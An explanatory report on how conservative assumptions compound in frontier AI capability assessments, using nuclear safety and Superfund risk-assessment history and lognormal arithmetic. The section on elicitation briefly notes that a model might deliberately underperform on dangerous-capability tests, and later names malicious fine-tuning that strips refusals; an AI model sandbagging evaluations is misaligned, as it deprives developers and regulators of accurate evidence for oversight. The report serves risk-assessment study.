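# Stacked Conservative Assumptions in AI Capability Assessment

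## What a conservative assumption is in a capability assessment

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The results determine how strictly a developer must guard a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each set levels of ability that trigger stronger security and deployment controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises.

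Tests can miss an ability, and a model can gain new ones after testing, so assessors lean towards caution. They may assume that the model is more capable than its test score indicates, or that an attacker will improve it. A conservative assumption is one that the assessor expects to make the assessed danger larger than the best estimate, the value they think most accurate. Several such assumptions in one assessment form a stack.

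### From threat to decision

An assessment starts from a threat scenario, a description of who might use the model to do what harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out a way to argue that a model poses no serious cyber threat, builds the scenario from a threat actor, a harm vector (the means of attack) and a target. In one of its examples, the model helps a person without technical expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The choice of actor matters because an expert may get results out of a model that no novice could. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), developers' published thresholds often don't specify whether they apply to novices or experts, and tests that take too little account of expert attackers can understate the risk.

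Evaluators can't let a tester attack a real power grid, so they use a proxy test, a task that is safe to run and close enough to the dangerous one to stand in for it. For the scenario above, that might be a set of practice networks with planted weaknesses. Evaluators can run the test automatically, with or without human oversight, or as an uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without the model. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states that failure on a proxy is reassuring only if success on the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If another route leads to the harm, a model can fail the test and still be dangerous.

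Next, evaluators try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They refine the prompts, supply tools, add scaffolding (software that lets the model plan, run code and try again) or fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task). Poor elicitation produces a low score that reflects the evaluators' effort more than the model's ability. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that evaluators may allow a model fewer attempts, less computing time per answer and weaker tools than later users will have. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test showed and the ability better elicitation would show.

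How far evaluators can close the gap depends on the threat. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think a claim of adequate elicitation may be defensible if evaluators use fine-tuning and versions without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. For harm a model might do on its own, they saw no way to justify the claim in 2024, because evaluators would have to come close to the model's true limit and the model might underperform on purpose.

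Suppose the model breaks into 3 of 20 practice networks in the test. This score is already an estimate, because small differences in prompting and implementation can shift it, as Ziosi and colleagues note. The assessor must then use it to infer real-world ability, in this case what the model would let a novice do to a defended target. This is difficult because real tasks have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure, and they often unfold in complex surroundings that respond to what the attacker does. A capability test also measures only what a model can do, while risk depends as well on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

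The assessor then compares the inferred ability with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that the main companies' thresholds differ substantially, which makes it difficult for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed one. The same result of 3 out of 20 could fall below one company's threshold and above another's.

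A finding that the model is below the threshold is a rule-out. Assessors who cannot reach that finding report that they "cannot rule out" the ability, which is a weaker statement than saying the model has it. Either finding has consequences. Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), a developer that cannot judge the risk acceptable must take measures before going ahead. It can withhold, restrict or recall the model, and it then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission says this part is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

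A low score needs much more support than a high one. A model that breaks into the practice networks has shown that it can do so, but a low score is reassuring only if the scenario covered the real threats, the proxy was good and the elicitation was adequate. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this reasoning from low scores an "inability argument" and adds another premise, that the model must stay incapable throughout its deployment, even as it learns or its developers modify it. Assessors can seldom prove all of these premises. When they can't prove one, they can make a conservative assumption, which means supposing that the premise fails to some degree and checking whether the model would still be below the capability threshold.

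### Conservatism and its relatives

Nuclear engineers have long made assessments of this kind, and their vocabulary is more exact than the one used in AI. Representatives of UK nuclear operators wrote the Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide to preparing the documents in which an operator argues that a facility is safe. Under the guide, an approach is conservative if its models, data and assumptions should lead to a result on the safe side of the best estimate. In its example, a worker's radiation dose in an accident is 60 millisieverts (mSv) when assessed conservatively, while the best estimate is 15 mSv.

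The cautious figure is four times the realistic one. Elsewhere the Forum gives 20 mSv to a worker as an example of the dose above which an operator must carry out design basis analysis, the demanding form of assessment for which UK regulators require conservatism. A cautious analyst could therefore conclude that an accident needs this analysis when a realistic analyst would conclude that it doesn't.

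The Forum has good reasons for wanting the cautious figure there. If the radioactivity of a liquid varies from batch to batch and the analyst uses the average, the calculated dose may be just under 20 mSv even though there is a significant chance that the true dose exceeds that limit. The error is worse if the most radioactive batches also heat themselves, because that can cause accidents the analysis has left out. The Forum calls such a sudden change for the worse a cliff-edge effect.

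Four related terms describe caution of the wrong size or in the wrong direction. Suppose 60 mSv is just enough to cover the uncertainty in the example above.

- An over-conservatism is a conservatism larger than the uncertainty requires. An assessed dose of 200 mSv would be one.
- An under-conservatism is meant to cover the uncertainty but is too small to do so, as a dose of 25 mSv would be.
- An optimism puts the result on the unsafe side of the best estimate, at 10 mSv for instance.
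- A worst case is a value that no credible case exceeds. Analysts sometimes adopt it as the conservative value, but the Forum warns that it may be far too cautious.

The Forum calls it over-conservative to assume that a building will collapse completely in any earthquake stronger than the one it was designed for, because in a slightly stronger one the structure will probably degrade gradually. Its example of the opposite error is an author who learned of two fires in a facility within ten years, argued that new precautions would prevent any more, and entered a frequency of one fire in ten thousand years.

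All of these terms depend on the best estimate, which the Forum notes might mean the average, the middle value or the most common value. It recommends the average. The choice matters when a few cases are extreme. In one set of 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste, the average activity was 0.3 gigabecquerels, 99 in 100 consignments had 3.4 or less, and the highest so far had 29, almost a hundred times the average. An assessor who calls an assumption about an AI model conservative faces the same difficulty, usually with fewer measurements. Unless the assessor also gives a best estimate, a reader cannot tell how cautious the assumption is.

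### Caution for uncertainty and caution for convenience

The Forum's two main reasons for conservatism are to address uncertainty and to save work. Its example of saving work involves sealed sources, which are small capsules of radioactive material. An analyst can treat every capsule in a store as if it were the most radioactive one and write a single analysis for all of them. The Forum recommends this as long as it does not impose needless precautions on the less radioactive capsules. An AI developer does something similar if it tests only the version of a model with the fewest safeguards and applies the result to every product that contains the model.

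An analyst can remove caution of convenience at any time by doing the work it saved, but should reduce caution that covers uncertainty only when someone learns more about the thing in question. Problems arise when nobody can tell the two apart, and the Forum notes that authors sometimes do not make clear why they used a conservatism, or do not mention it at all. A shortcut that seemed harmless can cause trouble once later parts of the analysis depend on it, and by then it may be hard to find. The Forum therefore wants authors to label each conservatism, and each optimism, where it occurs.

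AI assessments have the same ambiguity. "We cannot rule out that the model crosses the threshold" may mean that the evaluators tried hard and the evidence remained mixed, or that a conclusive test would have taken months and the developer preferred to install the safeguards. The decision can be sensible in both cases, but an outsider learns much about the model only in the first.

### The opposite meaning of "conservative"

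Some AI safety researchers use "conservative" in the opposite sense, calling evaluations conservatively biased when the tests underestimate the worst that a model could do. This follows ordinary scientific usage, in which a conservative claim goes no further than the evidence. The worst behaviour that testers find is a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible, so a report of only what they found is conservative as a claim about ability. But it errs toward understating the risk, and the Forum would call it optimistic.

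One model broke into 3 of 20 practice networks. If an assessor takes 15% as its true ability and makes no allowance for poor elicitation, the figure is conservative in the scientific sense but non-conservative in the safety sense, because it probably understates the danger. From here on, this report uses "conservative" only in the safety sense, for assumptions that make the assessed danger larger.

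### Where caution enters

An assessor can build caution into the measured value, the forecast or the threshold of an AI assessment. They can raise the measured value above the test score to allow for the elicitation gap. The sample safety framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes both state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins". Better elicitation leaves a smaller gap for a margin to cover, so a developer that improves its elicitation but keeps its old margin becomes more cautious, whether or not it meant to.

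The forecast concerns what the model or its successor will be able to do. Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual procedure, in which evaluators choose precursor abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, test for them, and call a halt if a model shows them. This works only if the gap in training compute between the precursor and the dangerous ability is large enough for a test to fall inside it. They argue that nobody can predict the size of the gap or be sure it exists, which is a reason to test early and allow generously for growth. European rules support a similar approach. The recitals reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* invoke the precautionary principle and call for developers to extrapolate current trends when they identify risks.

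Caution in setting the threshold is easier to overlook because it doesn't change the score. A developer can define the threshold by a lesser harm or a less skilled attacker, or can respond to precursor abilities as though they were the dangerous ones. A model may then cross the threshold and still be well short of the ability the developer was worried about.

The margins in AI practice fall under these headings:

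- an allowance for the elicitation gap;
- an allowance for malicious fine-tuning, further training by or for an attacker to raise a model's harmful ability or remove its refusals;
- a compute buffer, which covers growth in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) between one round of tests and the next;
- an early threshold, below the level at which the serious harm would begin.

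The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires a safety margin that accounts for improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation and the failure of safeguards. It does not specify whether a developer should make one allowance for all three or a separate one for each. The difference is large because separate allowances tend to multiply when an assessor combines them.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that, if capabilities keep accelerating, models will eventually cross dangerous thresholds, and developers will have to base their safety arguments on safeguards rather than on a lack of dangerous capabilities. Stacked margins can make a model appear to cross a threshold before it actually does. This raises the questions of whether the margins put every frontier model over its threshold regardless of how it performs, and whether an evaluation is then still informative.

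## How margins multiply when they are combined

The Safety Case Forum shows how separate allowances multiply with the example of an accident that releases radioactive material into the air. The dose to a worker depends on several inputs, including how much material the building holds, what fraction of it escapes and what fraction of that passes through the filters. If the analyst gives each of these three inputs a value ten times worse than its best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate. The Forum thinks most safety professionals would find that figure too cautious.

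They may be right, depending on how uncertain the three inputs are. If each could easily be ten times worse than expected, the dose could be far more than ten times worse, so some large allowance is reasonable. Calculating its size takes a little probability theory.

### The lognormal distribution

Analysts describe an uncertain quantity with a probability distribution, which gives the chance that the true value falls in any given range. The quantity has a 5% chance of exceeding its 95th percentile. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, errors in either direction are equally likely. Analysts measure distance from the middle of the curve in standard deviations, written as z, and the 95th percentile lies at z = 1.645.

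Many uncertainties in risk assessment are factors. A release, for example, may be ten times larger or ten times smaller than expected. The lognormal distribution suits these uncertainties, while a bell curve suits errors that add, such as "plus or minus 5". A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, so "ten times larger" and "ten times smaller" are equally far from the middle. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ (sigma), measures how uncertain the quantity is and is called the spread here. The median is the middle value, which the true value is equally likely to exceed or fall below. A value z spreads above the median on the logarithmic scale is e^(zσ) times the median.

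On the ordinary scale, a lognormal distribution has a long tail of high values, which pulls the mean upwards. Finkel's *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) gives the example of a quantity with a median of 10 and an uncertainty of a factor of 25 in each direction. Its most likely value is about 0.75, its mean is 36.5 and its 95th percentile is 141. The median, the most likely value and the mean could each pass for a "best estimate", although the mean is almost fifty times the most likely value.

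### The compounding formula

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its inputs. If the inputs are lognormal and independent, their product is also lognormal, and the square of its spread (the standard deviation of its logarithm) is the sum of the squares of the inputs' spreads. Three inputs with a spread of 1 each therefore give a product with a spread of √3, or about 1.73. The spread would be 3 if the errors were always high or low together, but independent errors often partly cancel.

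A stack ignores this cancelling. An analyst who sets every input z spreads above its median raises the logarithm of the product by z times the sum of the spreads. Dividing that distance by the spread of the product gives z′, the position of the stack in the distribution of the product:

z′ = z × (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

If all n inputs have the same spread, σ cancels and the formula simplifies to z′ = z√n. In the table, the analyst sets each of the n inputs at its 95th percentile. The last column shows the result of multiplying the 5% chances together, which is a common mistake.

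| Inputs at their 95th percentile | z′ | Percentile of the stacked result | Chance that the true value is higher | Chance according to the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 99.0th | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 5 | 3.68 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 10 | 5.20 | 99.99999th | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 trillion |

Critics of US environmental regulation used the shortcut in the 1980s, and Finkel called it close to "sleight-of-hand". The shortcut counts only the cases in which every input turns out higher than the analyst assumed. The product can also exceed the stacked result if one input is much higher than assumed and the others are somewhat lower. Finkel's corrected figure for three inputs is the 99.8th percentile, as in the table. He thought the difference could matter a great deal to an official worried about underestimating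 a risk, though he accepted that an underestimate is unlikely by either calculation.

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, treats the same problem for products of lognormal inputs and finds that the amount of compounding depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen for each. The percentile has a large effect. With three equally uncertain inputs, setting each at its 75th percentile puts the product at about its 88th percentile, and setting each at its 90th puts the product at its 98.7th. Setting each at its 99th leaves a chance of only about 1 in 36,000 that the true value is higher.

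The formula can also be used in reverse. To get a result at the 95th percentile from three equally uncertain inputs, an analyst should set each input at about its 83rd percentile.

### How large the overstatement becomes

A percentile shows how improbable a stacked result is, but a decision often depends on the result's size. If "ten times worse than the best estimate" in the Forum's example is the 95th percentile of each input, and the best estimate is the median, then each input has a spread of about 1.4 and the product has a spread of about 2.42. The true 95th percentile of the dose is then about 54 times the best estimate. Stacking gave 1,000 times the best estimate, which is more than eighteen times too high for an analyst who wanted a 95th percentile.

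With n inputs of this kind, the stacked estimate grows as 10^n while the true 95th percentile grows as 10^√n, so the gap widens quickly as n increases.

| Inputs, each ten times worse | Stacked result (multiple of best estimate) | True 95th percentile | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 26 | 4 times |
| 3 | 1,000 | 54 | 19 times |
| 5 | 100,000 | 172 | 580 times |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1,450 | 7 million times |

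These figures change if "best estimate" means the mean, as the Forum recommends. The 95th percentile of a lognormal quantity is never more than about 3.9 times its mean, however uncertain the quantity is, because a wider spread also raises the mean. A value ten times the mean lies at the 98.4th percentile or higher. Combining three such inputs puts the stack at the 99.99th percentile or beyond, so the Forum's example is more extreme if "best estimate" means the mean than if it means the median.

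Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, makes a similar calculation for a fictitious accident at a nuclear facility and finds large differences between the 95th percentile of the result and the value that comes from setting every input at its upper bound. Jamali reports that the results change little when the inputs follow other distributions, which matters because nobody can be sure that a real input is lognormal. He also warns that caution often goes from reasonable to extreme faster than expert analysts expect, and proposes the mean as the standard value for an uncertain input.

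A case in the Forum's guide illustrates this. One UK operator routinely calculated both a worst case and a best estimate, and for doses from inhaled or swallowed material the two differed by a factor of about 200. When the operator reviewed the assumptions, it found that the "best estimate" already contained many conservative assumptions and was cautious enough to serve as the conservative figure. The analysts had been adding the worst case's margin to an estimate they didn't realize was already conservative.

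### When compounding is weak

The results so far assume that the inputs are independent and equally uncertain, and that the analyst multiplies them. Relaxing any of these assumptions can shrink the effect, sometimes to zero.

If one input is high whenever the others are, their errors no longer cancel. When the inputs rise and fall in perfect step, the spread of the product is the sum of their spreads. The stack of three 95th percentiles then lies exactly at the product's 95th percentile, and 1,000 is the right answer in the Forum's example. Partial dependence gives a result between this and the independent case. If each pair of the inputs' logarithms has a correlation of 0.5 (0 means unrelated and 1 means in perfect step), the stack lies at about the 97.8th percentile, and the true 95th percentile is about 280 times the best estimate.

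So an analyst who assumes inputs are independent when they tend to be high together will underestimate the risk. The formula for independent inputs gives 54 in this example, about a fifth of the true figure of 280. Finkel describes how an analyst who overlooks a route of exposure to a chemical may underestimate both the average concentration people meet and the number of people exposed. Allowances in an AI assessment could also have a common cause, for instance if safety training hides much of a model's ability and so makes both the elicitation gap and the gain from malicious fine-tuning large. If instead one input tends to be low when another is high, the errors cancel more than independent ones do, and the stack is more extreme than the formula predicts.

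The general formula gives the most weight to the input with the widest spread. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2004) makes this its main reply to the criticism that conservative assumptions compound, in the staff paper *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices*. The EPA concedes that the criticism is correct when all the inputs have the same variability and shape, but argues that they rarely do. Its example is an exposure calculation where the concentration of a chemical varies a thousandfold, while lifespan and the volume of air a person breathes vary by about 25%.

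In a simplified example, the 95th percentile of one input is ten times its median, and the 95th percentiles of two others are only 1.25 times theirs. Setting all three at their 95th percentiles gives a result 15.6 times the median, while the true 95th percentile is 10.2 times the median. The stacked result lies at about the 97.4th percentile, compared with the 99.8th when the spreads are equal. The result depends mainly on which input the analyst treats cautiously. Setting only the wide input at its 95th percentile puts the result at almost exactly the 95th. Setting only the two narrow ones there puts it at the 62nd, even though the analyst has made two conservative assumptions.

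A rule applied uniformly therefore produces different degrees of caution in different assessments. Finkel, who defends conservatism, counts this among the better arguments against it. In his example, a regulator compares two risk estimates, one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low and the other with a 1 in 10 chance. The regulator cannot see this difference in the figures and may spend more money on the smaller risk.

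Margins grow less when inputs are added than when they are multiplied. Suppose three sources each contribute a dose of 10 by best estimate and 15 at the 95th percentile, with independent, normally distributed errors. Adding the three upper values gives 45, while the true 95th percentile of the total is about 38.7. The sum of 45 is again at the 99.8th percentile, but it overstates the 95th percentile by only 16%. Adding three lognormal inputs, each set at ten times its best estimate, gives ten times the sum of the best estimates, whereas multiplying them gave a thousand times the product.

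EPA cites a 1997 study by Cogliano on adding the upper-bound cancer risks of several chemicals. As the number of chemicals grows, the sum becomes a less probable estimate of the overall risk, but EPA estimates that it is probably within a factor of 2 or 3 of a properly calculated upper bound. To judge whether a stack of conservative assumptions is harmful, an assessor therefore has to look at how the inputs combine as well as how many there are.

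### The Superfund dispute

The longest argument about compounding concerned Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. To decide how clean a site must be, EPA estimates the cancer risk to people exposed to it, largely by multiplying factors such as the concentration of a chemical, the amount of soil, water or air a person takes in, the years of exposure and the chemical's potency. GAO, the congressional auditor, noted in *Superfund* (1995) that these assessments can determine the cost of a clean-up and were very controversial, because they often had limited data and relied on assumptions, including that people might in future live on the contaminated land.

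*Conservatism & Uncertainty in Risk Assessment* (1992), from the Massachusetts environmental regulator (MA DEP), lists "compounding conservativeness" among criticisms heard across the country. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, claimed that upward biases at so many steps often made estimates exceed the risk to the average exposed person by orders of magnitude. That comparison is not quite fair, because EPA aimed to estimate the risk to people near the high end of exposure, not to the average person.

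In *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments* (1993), Burmaster and Harris compared EPA's guidance with the agency's own goals. EPA had decided that the cancer risk remaining after a clean-up should fall within a set range, and that no more than 5 to 10% of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above the goal. It called the corresponding level of exposure the "reasonable maximum exposure". According to Burmaster and Harris, EPA then issued guidance whose methods and exposure figures compounded conservative assumptions past that level, so clean-ups would protect people far more than the agency's criteria required.

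The arithmetic supports the reasoning behind this charge. When three equally variable inputs are each set at the 95th percentile, about 0.2% of people have exposures above the calculated one, while EPA's stated aim allowed 5 to 10%. Whether real Superfund assessments went that far depends on whether their inputs were equally variable, and EPA's staff paper maintains that they were not. In a typical assessment, the concentration varies most. EPA sets it at the 95% upper confidence limit on the average, which is a cautious estimate of the average but well below the highest concentrations on the site. It sets one or more of the less variable inputs at the 95th percentile. By the general formula, the result is much lower than if every input were set at the 95th percentile.

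EPA adds that a mean can be more cautious than a high percentile. In its hypothetical example, 97 of 100 soil samples contain 1 part per million of a pollutant and the other three contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1 part per million, while the mean is about 19 (the staff paper misplaces the decimal point and prints 1.947). The paper acknowledges that such cases are rare. Its defence of the agency's own methods is also weaker because it concedes that, without a detailed uncertainty analysis, nobody can determine where in the range of plausible outcomes an estimate lies.

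### Finkel's defence and what it leaves standing

In 1989, before Burmaster and Harris wrote, Finkel argued that critics were looking at only part of the calculation. An assessment can stack conservative assumptions and still understate the risk if it leaves out factors that would raise the estimate. He listed several that regulators knew about but seldom counted because they were hard to measure. For example, people may inhale more of a chemical while showering in contaminated water than they swallow by drinking it, dioxin reaches people through vegetables and milk as well as air, and the population around a rural waste site may grow.

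He thought the most serious omission was the difference in susceptibility between people. EPA treated everyone as equally susceptible to a carcinogen and usually estimated potency from laboratory animals bred to be alike. Preliminary work by Finkel suggested that about 5% of people could be 25 times more susceptible than the average person, and 1% about 100 times. If the animals happened to be as sensitive as a typical human, the official estimate would be at least 50 times too low for the most susceptible 2.5% of people. Even if the animals were more sensitive than 95% of humans, the true risk for 1% of the population could be four or more times the official estimate.

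Finkel admitted that covering unknown factors with deliberate overestimates elsewhere is "intellectually unsatisfying". A margin with no stated purpose can also be used to justify any amount of caution. His specific examples are stronger, but they show only that omissions and conservative assumptions bias estimates in opposite directions, and in any one assessment either effect could be larger. At a smelter in Tacoma, better data cut EPA's estimate of arsenic from the main stacks to about a quarter but doubled its estimate of leaks from valves and other sources close to the ground, and the two corrections roughly balanced.

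A direct test would compare cancer risk estimates from animals with cancer rates in people. Finkel cites one by Allen, Crump and Shipp, who did this for 23 substances and found that the two agreed on average, with large errors in both directions. He also gives the likely objection that the comparison covers only chemicals with usable human data, so it leaves out those that cause cancer in rodents but show no sign of doing so in people, where the overestimates would be. The comparison also tests estimates of potency, while Burmaster and Harris were complaining about estimates of exposure.

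His other argument is that a decision-maker who cares about the size of errors as well as their frequency should use the mean, which can exceed the 95th percentile for very uncertain quantities. His example has three inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 100. If each has a median of 1, the true 95th percentile of the product is about 700, but the mean is about 2,800. An official who insisted on the "correct" 95th percentile would therefore underestimate the expected risk by a factor of four. Multiplying three 90th percentiles gives about 7,000, or 2.5 times the mean, while multiplying three 95th percentiles gives about 86,000, or 30 times the mean.

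Finkel pressed the point further in 1994, when a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed EPA's methods. The committee could not agree about conservatism, and its report carried two opposed appendices. Finkel's appendix, *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, argues in a footnote that if the 95th percentile of each input is at or below its mean, a longer stack becomes less cautious relative to the mean. That is mathematically correct, but a lognormal input meets this condition only if its 95th percentile is more than about 220 times its median. In the Forum's example the multiple is 10, so each further input makes the stack more cautious relative to the mean.

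The rest of Finkel's appendix is mainly about which errors to prefer. An industry group had compared EPA's estimates to an inflated prediction of how long a taxi takes to reach the airport. Finkel replied that travellers want an inflated prediction, since missing a flight is worse than waiting for one. He also cited comparisons by Bailar, Cullen and others as signs that EPA's estimates were not markedly conservative, and acknowledged that the evidence was far from settled.

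The reply, the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, favours using the best available science and objects to a larger role for conservative value judgments. As Finkel summarises it, scientists would give a central estimate and officials would then add a margin of safety. He objects that officials cannot choose a sensible margin without knowing how bad the risk might be, and that one standard margin would be far too large for some risks and too small for others.

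The two sides disagree less about stacked inputs than the dispute suggests. Finkel wanted EPA to choose the most cautious scientific model that experts find plausible, for example when deciding whether a chemical has a safe dose. But he wanted the agency to calculate the full distribution of the result from the model's numerical inputs, and then openly choose a percentile. He criticised EPA for implying that its estimates were 95th percentiles when they contained several 95th percentiles multiplied together. An assessor who followed his plan would have no reason to multiply one 95th percentile by another.

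## What nuclear safety analysts found about stacked assumptions

Reactor licensing moved away from stacked conservative inputs and towards calculating the full distribution of the result, much as Finkel wanted EPA to do. This was partly because cautious values compound, and partly because analysts found that a pessimistic assumption early in a simulated accident could change every physical event after it, sometimes making the accident look milder. Superfund estimates don't have this second problem, because they are largely products of factors, so a more cautious factor always raises the answer.

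### The accident and the temperature limit

Most of this experience comes from analysing the loss-of-coolant accident. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, water at about 300°C carries heat away from the fuel and stays liquid only because it is under about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses, and much of the water turns to steam and escapes. The chain reaction stops within seconds, but radioactive products in the fuel keep decaying and give off 6 or 7% of full power just after shutdown. Emergency systems inject cold water, which has to refill the bottom of the reactor vessel before it can rise through the core. Until the water reaches the fuel, only steam cools much of it, and the fuel heats up.

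The fuel sits inside long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding, which hold in the radioactive material. Licensing calculations therefore focus on the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature the cladding reaches. The usual limit for a pressurised water reactor is 1,200°C. Around that temperature, zirconium reacts quickly with steam. The reaction releases hydrogen and more heat, and can leave the metal so brittle that it shatters when the cold water reaches it.

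The temperature limit includes its own margin. Regulators use cladding temperature as a convenient proxy for whether the cladding will hold. *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2009 safety guide (SSG-2) from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), recommends making such limits conservative enough to leave room for uncertainty beyond them. A calculated peak of 1,150°C therefore does not mean the fuel is 50 degrees from failure, because both the limit and the calculation are conservative.

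### From prescribed pessimism to realistic calculation

In the early 1970s engineers could not calculate such an accident realistically, because they had few experiments on steam and water moving together at high speed and their computers were small. In January 1974 US regulators responded by requiring pessimistic assumptions. Under Appendix K of the federal reactor regulations, an applicant had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the pipe broke, and that the decay heat was 1.2 times the value in the engineering standard of the day. Together these two requirements put decay heat about 22% above the standard's figure. If the calculation showed a spot on a fuel rod drying out while the water was escaping, the applicant could not assume that efficient boiling resumed there during that stage, even if conditions favoured it. The applicant also had to assume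 the most damaging single failure in the emergency cooling equipment. An earlier IAEA report on accident analysis describes this kind of prescribed pessimism as the initial approach in most countries.

The method was convenient because an applicant could compare a single calculated number with the limit, and nobody had to estimate how uncertain that number was. The reasoning was that if a reactor modeled this pessimistically stayed below 1,200°C, a real one would too.

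Experiments and better computer programs weakened the case for prescribed methods. In September 1988, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published an amended rule that let applicants use realistic calculations, provided that they estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. Applicants could still use Appendix K. Mendizábal and Pelayo, who assessed the realistic methods for Spain's nuclear regulator, date the change to 1989 in *Regulatory Challenges Posed by the "Best-estimate Plus Uncertainty" Methodologies* (2008), but that is the year the Commission published its guide to acceptable calculations.

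### What SSG-2 says against conservative assumptions

By 2009 many countries allowed realistic calculations, and paragraph 1.6 of SSG-2 explains why their use was growing. Three of its reasons are faults in the conservative approach:

- Conservative assumptions may predict the wrong course of events or unrealistic timing.
- They may exclude important physical phenomena, so that analysts overlook sequences of events that matter for safety.
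- They often do not show the real margin to the limit.

The guide says that hidden margins occur "often" and that a distorted course of events "may sometimes" result, but it gives no count of either. Both claims are agreed judgements of practitioners, supported by the mechanisms the guide describes and by cases from individual plants.

Timing matters because operators use these calculations to prepare for accidents. A procedure that allows twenty minutes for a task won't work if the core dries out in ten, and one that assumes ten minutes may rush operators into a mistake if they have thirty. The guide therefore recommends more realistic analysis for studying how an accident develops, and reports that several countries use realistic methods to write emergency procedures.

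In an example with invented temperatures, a realistic calculation gives a peak of 900°C, and four independent uncertainties could each move it up or down with a standard deviation of 40°C. Setting all four at their 95th percentiles adds about 66°C for each and gives 1,163°C, only 37°C below the 1,200°C limit. The true 95th percentile of the peak temperature is about 1,032°C, which leaves a margin of 168°C. A plant owner who knows only the 1,163°C figure may spend money on a problem that does not exist. A regulator who compares this plant with one that used a realistic method may wrongly conclude that this plant is the less safe of the two.

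Hidden margin also has commercial value. The earlier IAEA report describes how the operator of Finland's Loviisa plant used advanced models to show that the margins were large enough to raise the plant's power, and says the plant could keep a high level of safety. Raising the power uses up some of the margin that the better calculation reveals, so operators have a motive to call old methods too cautious. There can also be a safety benefit, since SSG-2 notes that realistic calculations can avoid needlessly strict settings on protection systems and so reduce unnecessary emergency shutdowns. Where the margin is large, however, SSG-2 describes a conservative calculation as the sensible choice because it is simpler and cheaper.

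The second edition of IAEA's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, which replaced SSG-2 in 2019, keeps the warnings about misleading sequences, unrealistic timescales and concealed phenomena. It adds that pessimistic assumptions can cancel each other out. It no longer lists greater operating flexibility among its purposes, as the 2009 edition did, and gives only compliance with regulations and improvements in safety. The guide sets out four ways to analyse an accident:

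| Approach | Computer model | Assumptions about which systems work | Starting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Pessimistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |
| Combined | Realistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |
| Best estimate plus uncertainty | Realistic | Pessimistic | Realistic, with some unfavourable |
| Realistic | Realistic | Realistic | Realistic |

Analysts now rarely use the fully conservative approach, and the guide suggests it only where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited. That exception could cover many cases in a young field. The guide still classes the first three approaches in the table as conservative, each less so than the one before, and it describes the combined approach as common for the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand. Nuclear regulators therefore kept conservatism but stopped applying it to every part of the calculation.

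### Why a pessimistic input can make the result optimistic

To stack pessimistic inputs, an analyst needs to know which direction is bad for each of them. In Mendizábal and Pelayo's formal definition, one set of inputs "bounds" another if the model produces a worse result from it. The analyst therefore cannot tell which value of an input is pessimistic without knowing how it affects the model's result.

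In SSG-2's example of a small loss-of-coolant accident, assuming high core power can lower the calculated peak temperature, even though higher power means more heat. The extra heat makes more steam bubbles, which swell the mixture of steam and water until it covers more of the fuel rods and cools them. With invented figures, a run at normal power might give a peak of 850°C, and a run at the supposedly pessimistic high power only 810°C. An analyst who ran only the high-power case would report a figure 40 degrees too low and describe it as conservative.

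The worst value of an input can lie in the middle of its range, where calculating only the two ends would miss it. This can happen with the size of a pipe break in a reactor. A large break empties the reactor quickly, but it also lowers the pressure, which lets the emergency water in. A smaller break loses water more slowly but can keep the pressure high enough to hold some of the emergency water back. Analysts therefore run calculations for a range of break sizes as well as the largest.

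A value can also be pessimistic for one limit and optimistic for another. Escaping steam raises the pressure in the containment, the strong building around the reactor. An analyst checking whether the building will hold should assume a high pressure. But high pressure also helps emergency water flood the core, so an analyst checking the fuel should assume a low one. The earlier IAEA report therefore lists both a maximum-pressure and a minimum-pressure calculation for the same accident. For a broken steam pipe, it likewise lists one calculation to check whether cold water could restart the chain reaction and another to check the temperature in the containment, because each needs different starting conditions.

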